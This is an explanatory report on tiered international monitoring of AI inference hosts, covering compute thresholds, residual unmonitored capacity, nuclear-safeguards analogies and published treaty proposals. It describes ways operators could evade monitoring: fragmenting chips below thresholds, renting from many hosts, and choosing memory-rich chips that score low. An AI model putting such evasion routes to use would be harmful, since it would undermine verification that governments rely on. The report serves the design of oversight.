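# Tiered monitoring of AI inference providers and the capacity it leaves unchecked

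## What a tiered monitoring regime is and why one is proposed for inference

A tiered monitoring regime for AI inference is a set of international rules under which the level of checking depends on the size of the operator running AI models. Inspectors account for everything the largest operators run, check medium-sized operators by declaration and random inspection, and leave small ones unverified. Inference means running a trained AI model to produce outputs, such as text, computer code or commands to other software. Training is the earlier process of making the model by adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) using large amounts of data. Few organisations train advanced models but very many run them, so an agreement that limits inference as well as training must cover far more sites than one that limits training alone. Tiers are a way to decide where to send a limited number of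 inspectors.

### Inference and who provides it

When a person types a question into a chatbot, chips in a data centre generate the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As a rule of thumb, each token takes about two arithmetic operations for every parameter the model uses. Training takes about six per parameter for each token, because the chips must also calculate how to correct each parameter. Both use the same kind of arithmetic, and most leading AI chips can do either.

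Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity. Capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents instead. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A site with 1,000 H100s and 500 newer chips, each twice as fast as an H100, has 2,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion depends on whether chips are compared on arithmetic or memory, but the unit is adequate for a first picture.

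An inference provider, or host, is an organisation that runs AI models on chips it owns or rents, for customers or for itself. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own very large numbers of chips, which they rent out and use for their own services. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic serve their own models, largely on chips rented from cloud companies. Specialist hosts such as CoreWeave and Together AI rent out chips or serve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Small operators include university departments, start-ups, hospitals and hobbyists with their own servers.

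Because that definition includes the words "for itself", a developer that sets thousands of copies of an unreleased model to work on its own research is an inference provider, even though it sells nothing. The categories also overlap at a single site. For example, a start-up may serve a model published by a laboratory in another country, using chips rented from a specialist host that leases floor space from a property company. Any rule about size has to specify which of these organisations the chips count towards.

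### Why an agreement might limit inference

One reason to monitor inference sites is that they can become training sites. A large training run needs fast connections between chips, which some inference sites lack, but where those connections exist, switching to training mostly requires changing the software. Training also routinely includes inference. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, a model uses inference to produce many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the chips adjust the model towards the better attempts. An agreement that capped training but ignored every site labelled "inference" would leave a good deal of training unmonitored.

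The other reason is that many copies of a finished, capable model, running day and night, amount to a workforce, which may do work the agreement restricts, such as designing the next generation of AI systems or breaking into computer networks. Amodo, which builds verification tools and so has an interest in the matter, gives an example in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. A company might have to show that the model it is serving on certain chips, for instance for its own AI research, is a specific model that has passed agreed evaluations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describe a similar rule, under which developers would have to test future models for how much they help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before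 deploying the model on a large scale.

These examples restrict which model runs. An agreement could instead restrict how much computing goes into some kind of work, or what the outputs are for. Purpose is the hardest to check, because a request to fix a bug in training code looks much like any other programming request. Designers therefore use things they can measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that ideal coordination might restrict both dangerous development and dangerous deployment, but that AI safety is not yet understood well enough to state such a goal precisely. The paper instead uses limits on the computing spent in pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training) as a proxy.

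Inference capacity is an even cruder proxy. The chip count is the same whether a thousand chips are drafting insurance letters or searching for software vulnerabilities. The main objection to limiting inference at all is therefore that a flat cap would mostly restrict harmless users. Monitoring is proposed for the same reason, because if inspectors can establish what a large host is running, the agreement can leave ordinary services alone.

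### Three tiers

Checking every operator is impractical. Eight H100s fit in a single server that takes up part of one rack, but inspecting that server involves travelling to it, negotiating access and protecting customers' data, and this work does not shrink in proportion to the server's size. Verification without restraint could also expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power, as Baker and colleagues warn. One of their remedies is to confine verification to large-scale computing. They limit their own scope to activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so that inspectors need not intrude on smaller ones.

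Choussat and Khoja (2026), both at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argue roughly that monitoring the largest companies would be enough. Their paper, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, responds to sceptics who hold that a slowdown agreement with China would need futuristic technology to prevent cheating. It proposes that the two governments simply give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This argument has force for the development of new frontier models, because so few companies do it, but less for inference. Anyone who has downloaded or stolen a model's parameters can run it on rented chips, and the owner of those chips need not be a major AI company. A buyer who wants to avoid the auditors can use a host just below the monitoring threshold or spread the work over ten smaller ones. Dividing capacity among units that each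 fall below a threshold is called fragmentation, and a regime with a single threshold and no monitoring below it encourages this.

The three-tier design puts a band of lighter checking between the companies under full scrutiny and the operators under none.

Inspectors account for the full capacity of providers in the upper tier, such as a cloud company with data centres on several continents. Each provider reports its chips and workloads, and inspectors reconcile the two to make sure no large use is missing, a procedure known as compute accounting. This is expensive and intrusive, but there are few such companies and they hold much of the world's AI capacity.

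In the middle tier, a provider formally declares its chips, sites, owners and uses, and inspectors check a random selection of these declarations by visiting at short notice. A provider in this tier might be a specialist host that rents halls in two or three buildings and serves open-weight models to business customers. The host may go uninspected in most years, but it has a reason to declare honestly because it does not know which years those will be.

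A university laboratory with a few dozen chips would be in the lower tier, where nobody verifies how chips are used. This exemption is deliberate, but it makes sense only if the total unchecked capacity, or residual, is too small or too scattered for anyone to use for a serious breach. The residual includes the lower tier and every other chip whose use goes unverified, such as those a larger provider has concealed.

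Military sites, consumer devices and hosts in states outside the agreement are gaps that tiers alone do not close.

### Declared and undeclared facilities

Verification, as in arms control, means checking that the parties to an agreement do what they promised. It matters most between rivals, because a state may be willing to limit its own AI only if it can see that the other side does the same. Limiting its AI alone could leave it at a strategic disadvantage.

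Baker and colleagues split the task according to what a state has declared. For declared uses, inspectors need to confirm that models and outputs were produced as the operator claims, and that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require. Undeclared uses may occur in a known data centre, so inspectors must account for all of its use. They may also occur on chips at unreported locations, either in a hidden data centre or in a large collection dispersed over many sites.

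Tiers organise monitoring at facilities that inspectors know about, but they don't help find hidden ones. For that, states depend on satellite images, intelligence agencies and insiders who are willing to talk. Finding one secret data centre proves a breach, but no number of clean inspections can prove that none exists. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, counts this "asymmetric burden of proof" among the main challenges of the field, along with the tradeoff between transparency and security, since giving inspectors more access also exposes more information to theft.

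Most verification detects breaches rather than preventing them. Inspectors find and report that a host ran something it should not have run, and governments decide what to do. Prevention would require something like a chip that cannot run a workload without approval. That would be stronger, but whoever controls the approval could shut down a rival's economy. Baker and colleagues therefore urge caution with verification mechanisms that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

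Detection can still deter a violator that expects to be discovered before it gets what it wants. This is harder to achieve with inference, because a large training run may last for months, giving inspectors time to notice it, while a large fleet of chips might finish a harmful inference task in days. A government may also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues point out that the parties could then presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and could make the refusal itself a procedural violation.

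Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure physical traces such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three, which depend on people, could give states some assurance today with little preparation, though how much is unclear. It will probably be possible to circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, and many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

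### The position in December 2026

No treaty limits inference or sets up tiered monitoring of the companies that provide it. The United States and China, whose participation would matter most, have begun to talk about AI, but on a much narrower agenda. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue in November, Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said in *Urgent* (2026) that the dialogue was meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. His remarks, in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026),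 concern testing, alerts and human control, not counting chips. In Shenzhen the leaders agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

A single arms-control treaty may never be agreed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* instead forecasts a layered arrangement, with technical channels between expert bodies and political oversight above them, taking shape over at least one to two years. It also notes that Beijing has no body clearly empowered to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, which is an obstacle because agreed thresholds need an institution on each side that can define and defend them.

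Research groups have produced the detailed designs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research, while people kept access to current, safe applications. The newest contribution is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. The paper draws on past cooperation between the two countries and examines how broad governance goals can become concrete claims that someone can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, which are oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Its stated aim is to support dialogue and prepare for more capable systems. Shih, Song and colleagues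 say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that workable arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with authorities and industry.

The closest existing arrangement is voluntary auditing in the United States. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and form a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text acknowledges that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud hosts, attended the event but did not sign,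 according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) reports the resulting timetable in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

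An outside auditor inside a large AI company somewhat resembles the upper tier, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) supports the principle that self-reporting is no substitute for external oversight. But each company hires its own auditor, and no foreign government is involved. The controls are meant to monitor how models behave, in particular to ensure that they do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways", a White House phrase quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of the dated commitments requires a company to state how many chips it has or account for what they run.

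## Deciding how much unmonitored capacity can be tolerated

Before drawing any tier boundary, negotiators have to decide how much unmonitored capacity they can accept, because the boundaries and the monitoring in each tier depend on it. Suppose they conclude that anyone with 1,000 H100-equivalents to spare for a month could defeat the agreement. A host with 2,000 could not then be in the lower tier. In the middle tier, inspectors would have to visit often enough to detect a diversion of 1,000 chips in less than a month. The limit also determines how accurate the accounting must be in the upper tier, where a 1% error at a provider with a million H100-equivalents would hide 10,000. If the limit were 100,000, the requirements for all three tiers could be much looser.

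### Capacity and time

A significant violation is the smallest breach that would defeat the purpose of the agreement. It has to be measured as capacity multiplied by time, because 1,000 chips running for one day do as much work as 100 running for ten days. A convenient unit is the chip-day, the work one H100 does in 24 hours.

Unmonitored capacity is tolerable if nobody can use it to commit a significant violation before the breach is detected. Let V be the number of chip-days that counts as a significant violation, and T the number of days a breach would go undetected. Let R be the coordinated residual, the largest number of unmonitored chips that one actor could direct to a single purpose. Then R × T must be smaller than V.

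T is the hardest term to set. For a mid-sized host, it depends on how often inspectors visit. Nobody inspects hosts in the lower tier, so a breach there may come to light only through an informer or an intelligence agency, perhaps years later. Designers therefore have to choose T for that tier on other grounds, such as how long a secretly trained model would give its owner an advantage.

### How nuclear inspectors set their figures

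Nuclear inspectors have worked with a rule of this kind since the 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its standard agreement promises "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" but defines neither term. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005), an advisory group of technical experts spent several years quantifying these terms. The group decided it needed values for the quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. It submitted estimates in 1977, and the agency accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

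The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This amount allows for losses in manufacturing. The time limits are based on the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. As a worst case, the agency assumes the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the processes and assembled every other component. The last column below gives the agency's timeliness goals, as Cochran reports them, for states where it has not ruled out undeclared nuclear activity.

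| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unused fuel or other compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

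The IAEA plans for both abrupt and protracted diversion of nuclear material. In an abrupt diversion, a state takes a significant quantity at once. In a protracted diversion, it takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. An AI host could likewise divert 1,000 chips for a month, or a few chips from each of its halls for a year. Frequent visits help against abrupt diversion, but only careful accounting over a long period would expose protracted diversion.

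Critics have attacked both the quantities and the time limits. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995), a report for the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, traced the 8 kg figure for plutonium to a 1967 United Nations document. The IAEA acknowledged that a weapon could contain less, but held that only nuclear-armed states with highly sophisticated techniques could build one. Cochran and Paine replied that the Nagasaki bomb had contained 6.1 kg, and that American designers had tested devices with much less by 1951. They called for the figure to be cut to 1 kg.

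They also argued that the threshold should be well below the amount needed for one weapon, because a violator can take material from several places. Likewise, if 30,000 chip-days of AI computing make a significant violation, inspectors cannot ignore 29,000 at each site.

Cochran and Paine say the agency kept its high figures partly because its budget was short and some plants could not have met a stricter standard. In their example, 15 kg of plutonium a year gets stuck in a fuel plant's machinery, and the operator can measure it only to within about 10%. After five years the uncertainty reaches 7.5 kg, and an inspector working to the 8 kg standard begins to worry. Under a 1 kg standard, the inspector would have to demand a shutdown and clean-out within the first year. Inspectors of AI hosts will face the same pressure. If they cannot account for a large cloud company's chips to better than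 2%, they will be tempted to declare that 2% harmless.

Cochran finds the 7–10 day conversion time for metal realistic, but objects that the agency allows itself a month to detect a diversion. He argues that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop the state from finishing a weapon. Inspections have also been less frequent than the goals require, because of limited resources and resistance from member states. For AI, T should therefore include the days needed to detect a violation, confirm it and act on it. The margin may be smaller than with plutonium, because chips need no conversion. A host that already has the model can replace a customer-service workload with a prohibited one within hours.

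### What counted as effective verification

During the Cold War, American officials had to explain to the Senate how a treaty could be acceptable if the Soviet Union might cheat undetected. Woolf (2011) points out in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, that no treaty is fully verifiable. In the 1970s, officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. The Reagan administration thought this too lax. Its standard of "effective verification" also covered breaches with no military value, because a state that violated treaties at will could still do political damage. Woolf found that, in practice, officials defending a treaty applied the two standards in much the same way.

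The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988) includes a speech in which Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, applied the standard to the new treaty eliminating intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union could hide a missile on its territory. Ruling that out would have required inspections anywhere, at any time, with no right of refusal, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same access on American soil. But the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without being seen, and the missiles would have little military value if it did none of this.

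That argument is weaker for AI. A hidden data centre needs electricity, cooling and staff, which outsiders may notice, but its operators can test and improve a model inside the building without having to do anything as visible as a missile launch.

How large a violation must be to be significant also depends on what the agreement permits. *Verification*, a 1985 study by Allan Krass for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argued that large arsenals made cheating harder, because each superpower had so many weapons that a useful violation would have had to be enormous and involve many people over many years. Krass considered one American scenario in which the Soviet Union secretly assembled 500 long-range missiles in ordinary-looking sheds, and thought it made no sense for any leader to run the risk. By the same reasoning, if a country may lawfully run millions of chips for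 some purpose, a few thousand hidden ones would add little. If the agreement bans that purpose altogether, those few thousand could put the cheating country ahead of every country that complies. A strict agreement must therefore leave less capacity unmonitored than a lenient one.

Governments may still disagree about how much uncertainty to accept, as they did over a ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors each year. The Soviet Union suspected that the inspectors would spy. In 1960 the Americans suggested 20 visits a year and the Soviets three, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. By February 1963 the Americans were asking for seven. Wiesner's *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* told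 President Kennedy that the talks had reached "a complete impasse". American officials had considered accepting five or six, but Wiesner saw no evidence that Moscow would agree. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's own administration could not settle how many visits were necessary.

On 15 July 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks. The treaty signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. Woolf attributes the omission of underground tests partly to the failure to agree on how many inspections to allow.

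In *Proving the Negative*, which applies the episode to limits on AI training, Daley (2026) argues that three and seven were both political judgements about how much remaining uncertainty a government should accept. Neither number came from seismology. He also warns that domestic opponents of an agreement can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance. Stating V and T in advance would not end such disputes, but the number of inspections would at least follow from an agreed estimate of the harm. Otherwise, negotiators may leave out whatever they cannot agree to inspect, as they did in 1963.

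### Converting a training limit into chips

For covert training, the size of the prohibited run can be converted into a number of chips. An H100 can theoretically perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that, so one chip does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a day. Dividing the total operations in the run by this number gives the chip-days it requires, and dividing again by the detection time in days gives the number of chips needed to finish the run in that time.

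| Size of training run (operations) | Chip-days | Chips needed in 30 days | Chips needed in 90 days | Chips needed in 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 2.9 million | 96,000 | 32,000 | 7,900 |
| 10²⁵ | 290,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 | 790 |
| 10²⁴ | 29,000 | 960 | 320 | 79 |

If the agreement prohibits runs above 10²⁵ operations and inspectors need 90 days to detect one, each actor must have fewer than 3,200 unmonitored chips. If detection takes a year, the limit falls to about 790. Negotiators can therefore trade faster detection against lower thresholds.

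The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is near the strict end. It sets the ceiling at 10²⁴ operations and allows an unmonitored facility no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s. One such facility would need about five years to reach the ceiling. Twenty under one controller would need 90 days if they were connected well enough.

Lower-precision arithmetic can roughly double a chip's speed and so halve the number of chips needed, while slow connections between sites increase the number. The table also holds the number of operations fixed, but the computing needed to reach a given capability falls as methods improve, so any figure for V will become outdated.

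### Converting inference into copies of a model

Inference has no comparable endpoint, but designers can estimate how many copies of a model a given number of chips would run. The figures below are illustrative assumptions, because speeds differ widely between models. At two operations per parameter, a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token requires 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Chips generating text spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory, so suppose an H100 runs at only a quarter of its training speed, or 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that speed, it produces 500 tokens a second.

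On those assumptions, 1,000 H100-equivalents produce 500,000 tokens a second. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, far faster than a person types, that is enough to run 10,000 copies continuously. The same hardware could run about 1,000 copies of a model ten times as large, or about 100,000 copies of one a tenth the size. Copies that read long documents need extra computing and memory, which could reduce these numbers several-fold.

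Running 10,000 copies for 30 days takes 30,000 chip-days, about the same as a training run of 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors gain more by interrupting the training run. If they stop it two-thirds of the way through, the violator has only an unfinished model, whereas a violator whose 10,000 copies are stopped after 20 days keeps 20 days of work, which may include a stolen database or a better design for the next model.

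V is harder to set for inference than for nuclear material. The IAEA could start from the amount of plutonium in a bomb, but nobody knows how many days of work by 10,000 copies of a model amount to a strategic advantage. The answer depends on the model and the task, so the agreement would need a separate V for each activity it restricts.

Baker and colleagues chose their scale of thousands of chips to follow near-frontier AI development. They add that it may be practical to check only much larger operations, with hundreds of thousands of chips. That may be enough for training the largest models, but it would be a very loose limit on inference because, on the assumptions above, 100,000 unmonitored chips could run a million copies of a model.

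### Three ways to measure the residual

Unmonitored capacity is easiest to report as a share of the world's AI capacity. *Verification for International AI Governance* considers a perfect system that covers 80% of a state's hardware, and concludes that how much the remaining 20% should worry other states depends on the political reasons for the agreement. It also depends on how many chips that 20% represents. Twenty per cent of 10,000 chips is 2,000, too few to train a model with 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Twenty per cent of 10 million is 2 million, more than 60 times what a run of 10²⁶ operations requires over the same period. Reporting only the share also hides growth, because at a constant share the number of unmonitored chips doubles whenever the total does.

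The absolute total, in H100-equivalents, avoids both problems, but it doesn't distinguish chips that could work together from chips that couldn't. The third measure, the coordinated residual, makes that distinction.

A smaller unmonitored residual can be more dangerous than a larger one, at least when the breach is a secret training run. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, a million of them (5%) might be unmonitored and spread across 50,000 laboratories and small firms, with 20 each and no common owner. To train a model with 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, 160 of these operators would have to link their machines and keep the secret. If the only unmonitored chips were instead 5,000 in a hidden hall belonging to one government, the residual would be 200 times smaller, at 0.025% of world capacity, but that government could finish the same training run in 58 days.

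Scattering chips across sites gives less protection against inference than against training. Copies of a model can work on separate tasks without exchanging much data, so they do not need to share a building. For this reason, Baker and colleagues treat chips in many locations as one large cluster if a single entity controls them. *Verification for International AI Governance* makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will also be able to train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that proves right, scattering will not protect against either kind of breach.

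An actor can also control chips it does not own. A customer can rent from many hosts, a criminal group can break into their machines, and a government can order every small operator on its territory to cooperate. Designers should therefore estimate the coordinated residual separately for each kind of violator. If one country had a tenth of the 50,000 small operators in the example, its government could direct 100,000 chips, even though no private company there controlled more than 20. For a treaty between states, the relevant figure is the 100,000. The total unmonitored capacity also matters because it is the most that any government or other actor could bring together. A government that conscripted thousands of laboratories would struggle to keep them all quiet, which shortens T, though it is hard to say by how much.

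### Danger at small scale

A serious breach using inference may not need a large amount of computing, although the analysis so far assumes that it does. Baker and colleagues concede that running a frontier model might be dangerous even on a small scale. On the assumptions used earlier, a single server with eight H100s could run 80 copies of a capable model. That may be plenty for breaking into a hospital network or helping someone design a pathogen, and a few correct answers might be enough. Inference has no physical minimum comparable to the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, so for some harms V may be smaller than any residual a practical regime could achieve.

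Lowering the thresholds would not solve this. Baker and colleagues note that it could bring even consumer hardware under inspection and would require more precise methods. Inspectors often rely on random samples and approximations, which make it hard to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. The power draw of an eight-chip operation could fall within the error of a large site's power meter. Such an operation also needs so few people that interviews and whistleblower programmes are unlikely to expose it.

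Tiered monitoring addresses only large-scale use, so other safeguards have to cover the rest. A regime can still be worthwhile if it prevents covert training and deployments of thousands of model copies, just as a limit on missiles was worthwhile although it did nothing about rifles. The main safeguard against small-scale misuse would be to keep dangerous models away from people who might misuse them, by testing models before release and protecting their parameters from theft. Baker and colleagues suggest that security features in chips, or devices that tap the network between them, might extend verification to small deployments. A developer could encrypt a model so that only chips with the required security features could run it, and inspectors could then account for every use.

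That would help only with models that have never left such chips. Anyone with usable parameters, published or stolen, could still run them on an ordinary server. The proposed chip features also need years of development, while the reply depends on such safeguards being in place when the agreement takes effect. The reply also does not specify which dangers the tiers should address and which the other safeguards should. A group with 80 copies might do in a year what 1,000 copies could do in a month, or might never manage it, depending on whether the task divides into independent parts. Negotiators would have to judge this separately for each harm, with little evidence about most of them.

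## Choosing the unit of capacity and setting the tier boundaries

The agreement has to specify what inspectors count and whose total each chip adds to before a limit on unmonitored capacity can become a tier boundary. Either choice can change a provider's tier even if no chips change hands.

### What to count

Most proposals count peak arithmetic speed, in operations per second. Manufacturers publish this figure, and it stays the same however the owner uses the chip. It varies with precision, the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Total processing performance (TPP), a measure used in American export controls, multiplies speed by bit length, so an H100 scores 15,840 at either precision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial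 Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent as 15,840 TPP.

China already counts its computing capacity but uses a different convention. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), operators report every quarter, and officials rate every type of chip by its theoretical peak in 32-bit arithmetic. Officials also inspect a random sample of at least a tenth of machine rooms and check electricity and traffic meters. An H100 reaches about 67 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so an "exaflop" (10¹⁸ operations a second) could mean 15,000 H100s in a Chinese declaration and 1,000 in an American one.

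For inference, any measure of peak speed has a more serious flaw, because chips generating text are usually limited by their memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can read their memory. To generate one token, they must read every parameter the model uses. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each and split across two H100s. Each chip has to read 50 gigabytes per token, which takes 15 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 0.1 milliseconds, so if the pair served a single user, its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

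Hosts avoid most of this waste by serving many users at once, since one reading of the parameters can produce a token for each of them. But each conversation needs its own memory. Two H100s have 160 gigabytes, so if the parameters fill 100 and each conversation needs 3, they can hold 20 conversations. The H200, a later Nvidia chip, has the same arithmetic speed but more memory, and two of them can hold 60. Each conversation then runs a little more slowly, because the chips have more data to read, but the two H200s produce about two and a half times as many tokens overall.

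| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 trillion | 15,840 | 1 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | 990 trillion | 15,840 | 1 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 2,368 | 0.15 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American limits on exports to China. It is slow at arithmetic but reads its memory faster than an H100. A host could own 107 H20s and stay just below a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, while having eight times as much memory as 16 H100s.

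Arithmetic speed still matters in training and when a model reads a long document, because the chips can then process many tokens together. A designer could therefore rate each chip on both speed and bandwidth and use the higher figure. An H20 would then count as 1.2 H100-equivalents and an H200 as 1.4. Scher and colleagues already use a "whichever is higher" rule for number formats. They leave memory out of the unit because it matters less than speed in AI training, though their institute, MIRI, proposed a memory amendment in 2026.

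Power draw is more useful for checking a provider's declaration than for setting a tier boundary. Inspectors can read a meter without seeing any customer's data, and a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). But newer chips do more work per watt, so a fixed limit in megawatts would permit more computing every year. A meter also cannot distinguish AI from cryptocurrency mining.

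Tokens served come closest to measuring what a host produces, but the main record of them is the host's own logs. A token from a small model also takes far less computing than one from a frontier model, so a threshold in tokens could put a translation service running a small model in the upper tier and exempt a fleet of highly capable agents.

### Whose total a chip adds to

Where several organisations share a site, the agreement could count the chips towards the site, the owner, the operator or the tenant.

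Scher and colleagues count chips by site and network. Their "covered chip cluster" is any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or networked to work together. Three eight-chip servers in the same building qualify. This suits training, in which chips must constantly exchange data. A company with 750 H100s might escape the definition by putting 15 in each of 50 buildings and running separate copies of a model in each.

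Counting by owner avoids that problem and may also be easier. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Epoch used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that owned them. Its catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounted for 15%.

A cloud company may know little about what its customers run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that cloud companies can still estimate how much computing each customer uses, from data they already keep for billing. The estimate doesn't show what the computing was for, since the same chips could have performed one training run, several small ones or ordinary inference. It also covers only one company's chips, so if a customer rents 900 chips from each of ten companies, none of those companies can see that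 the customer has 9,000 in total.

One workable rule is to count each chip once, under the organisation that controls the hardware (the host), and to combine the totals for all of that host's sites and subsidiaries. The host can admit inspectors or cut the power, so it is accountable for how many chips there are and where they are. A separate register would record the total capacity each tenant rents from all its hosts, and large tenants would be accountable for their workloads. If a tenant refused, the host would have to report those chips as unverified. A drawback of this register is that hosts would have to give an outside body the names of their large customers.

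### Thresholds in published proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only four set numerical thresholds. Three of those four include a threshold for computing capacity: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column of the table uses the training speed assumed earlier, 40% of the peak.

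| Proposal | Capacity threshold | H100-equivalents | What happens above it | Prohibited training run | Time for the largest exempt cluster to complete that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | Chips must be in declared, monitored facilities | 10²⁴ operations | 5 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ operations a second | About 100 | Licensing | 10²⁷ operations | 800 years |
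| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ operations a second | About 1,000 | Licensing | 10²⁷ operations | 80 years |

Scher and colleagues propose the lowest threshold, but it leaves the smallest margin because the training run they prohibit is a thousand times smaller. They estimate that 16 H100s could complete that run in two years, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of peak speed. The same chips would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, the size at which their draft requires approval for a training run.

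*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre also prohibit capacity above a second, higher limit, which is about 10,000 H100s in *A Narrow Path* and about 100,000 in Aguirre. If those limits applied to inference sites, they would outlaw some of the large facilities that the upper tier is meant to keep open under supervision.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a hypothetical scheme in which the method of monitoring depends on how much computing a site has and of what type. Inspectors would first exclude most ordinary processors, and perhaps sites with very few AI chips, because these could not support a large training run. They would confirm the exclusions by visiting and counting. For the rest, one option is to divide chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Cameras and physical inspections can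 confirm this without anyone reading the operator's code. More intrusive options include rerunning some of the reported work in a data centre that both sides trust. The paper says it is not yet possible to settle whether monitoring should start at 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents.

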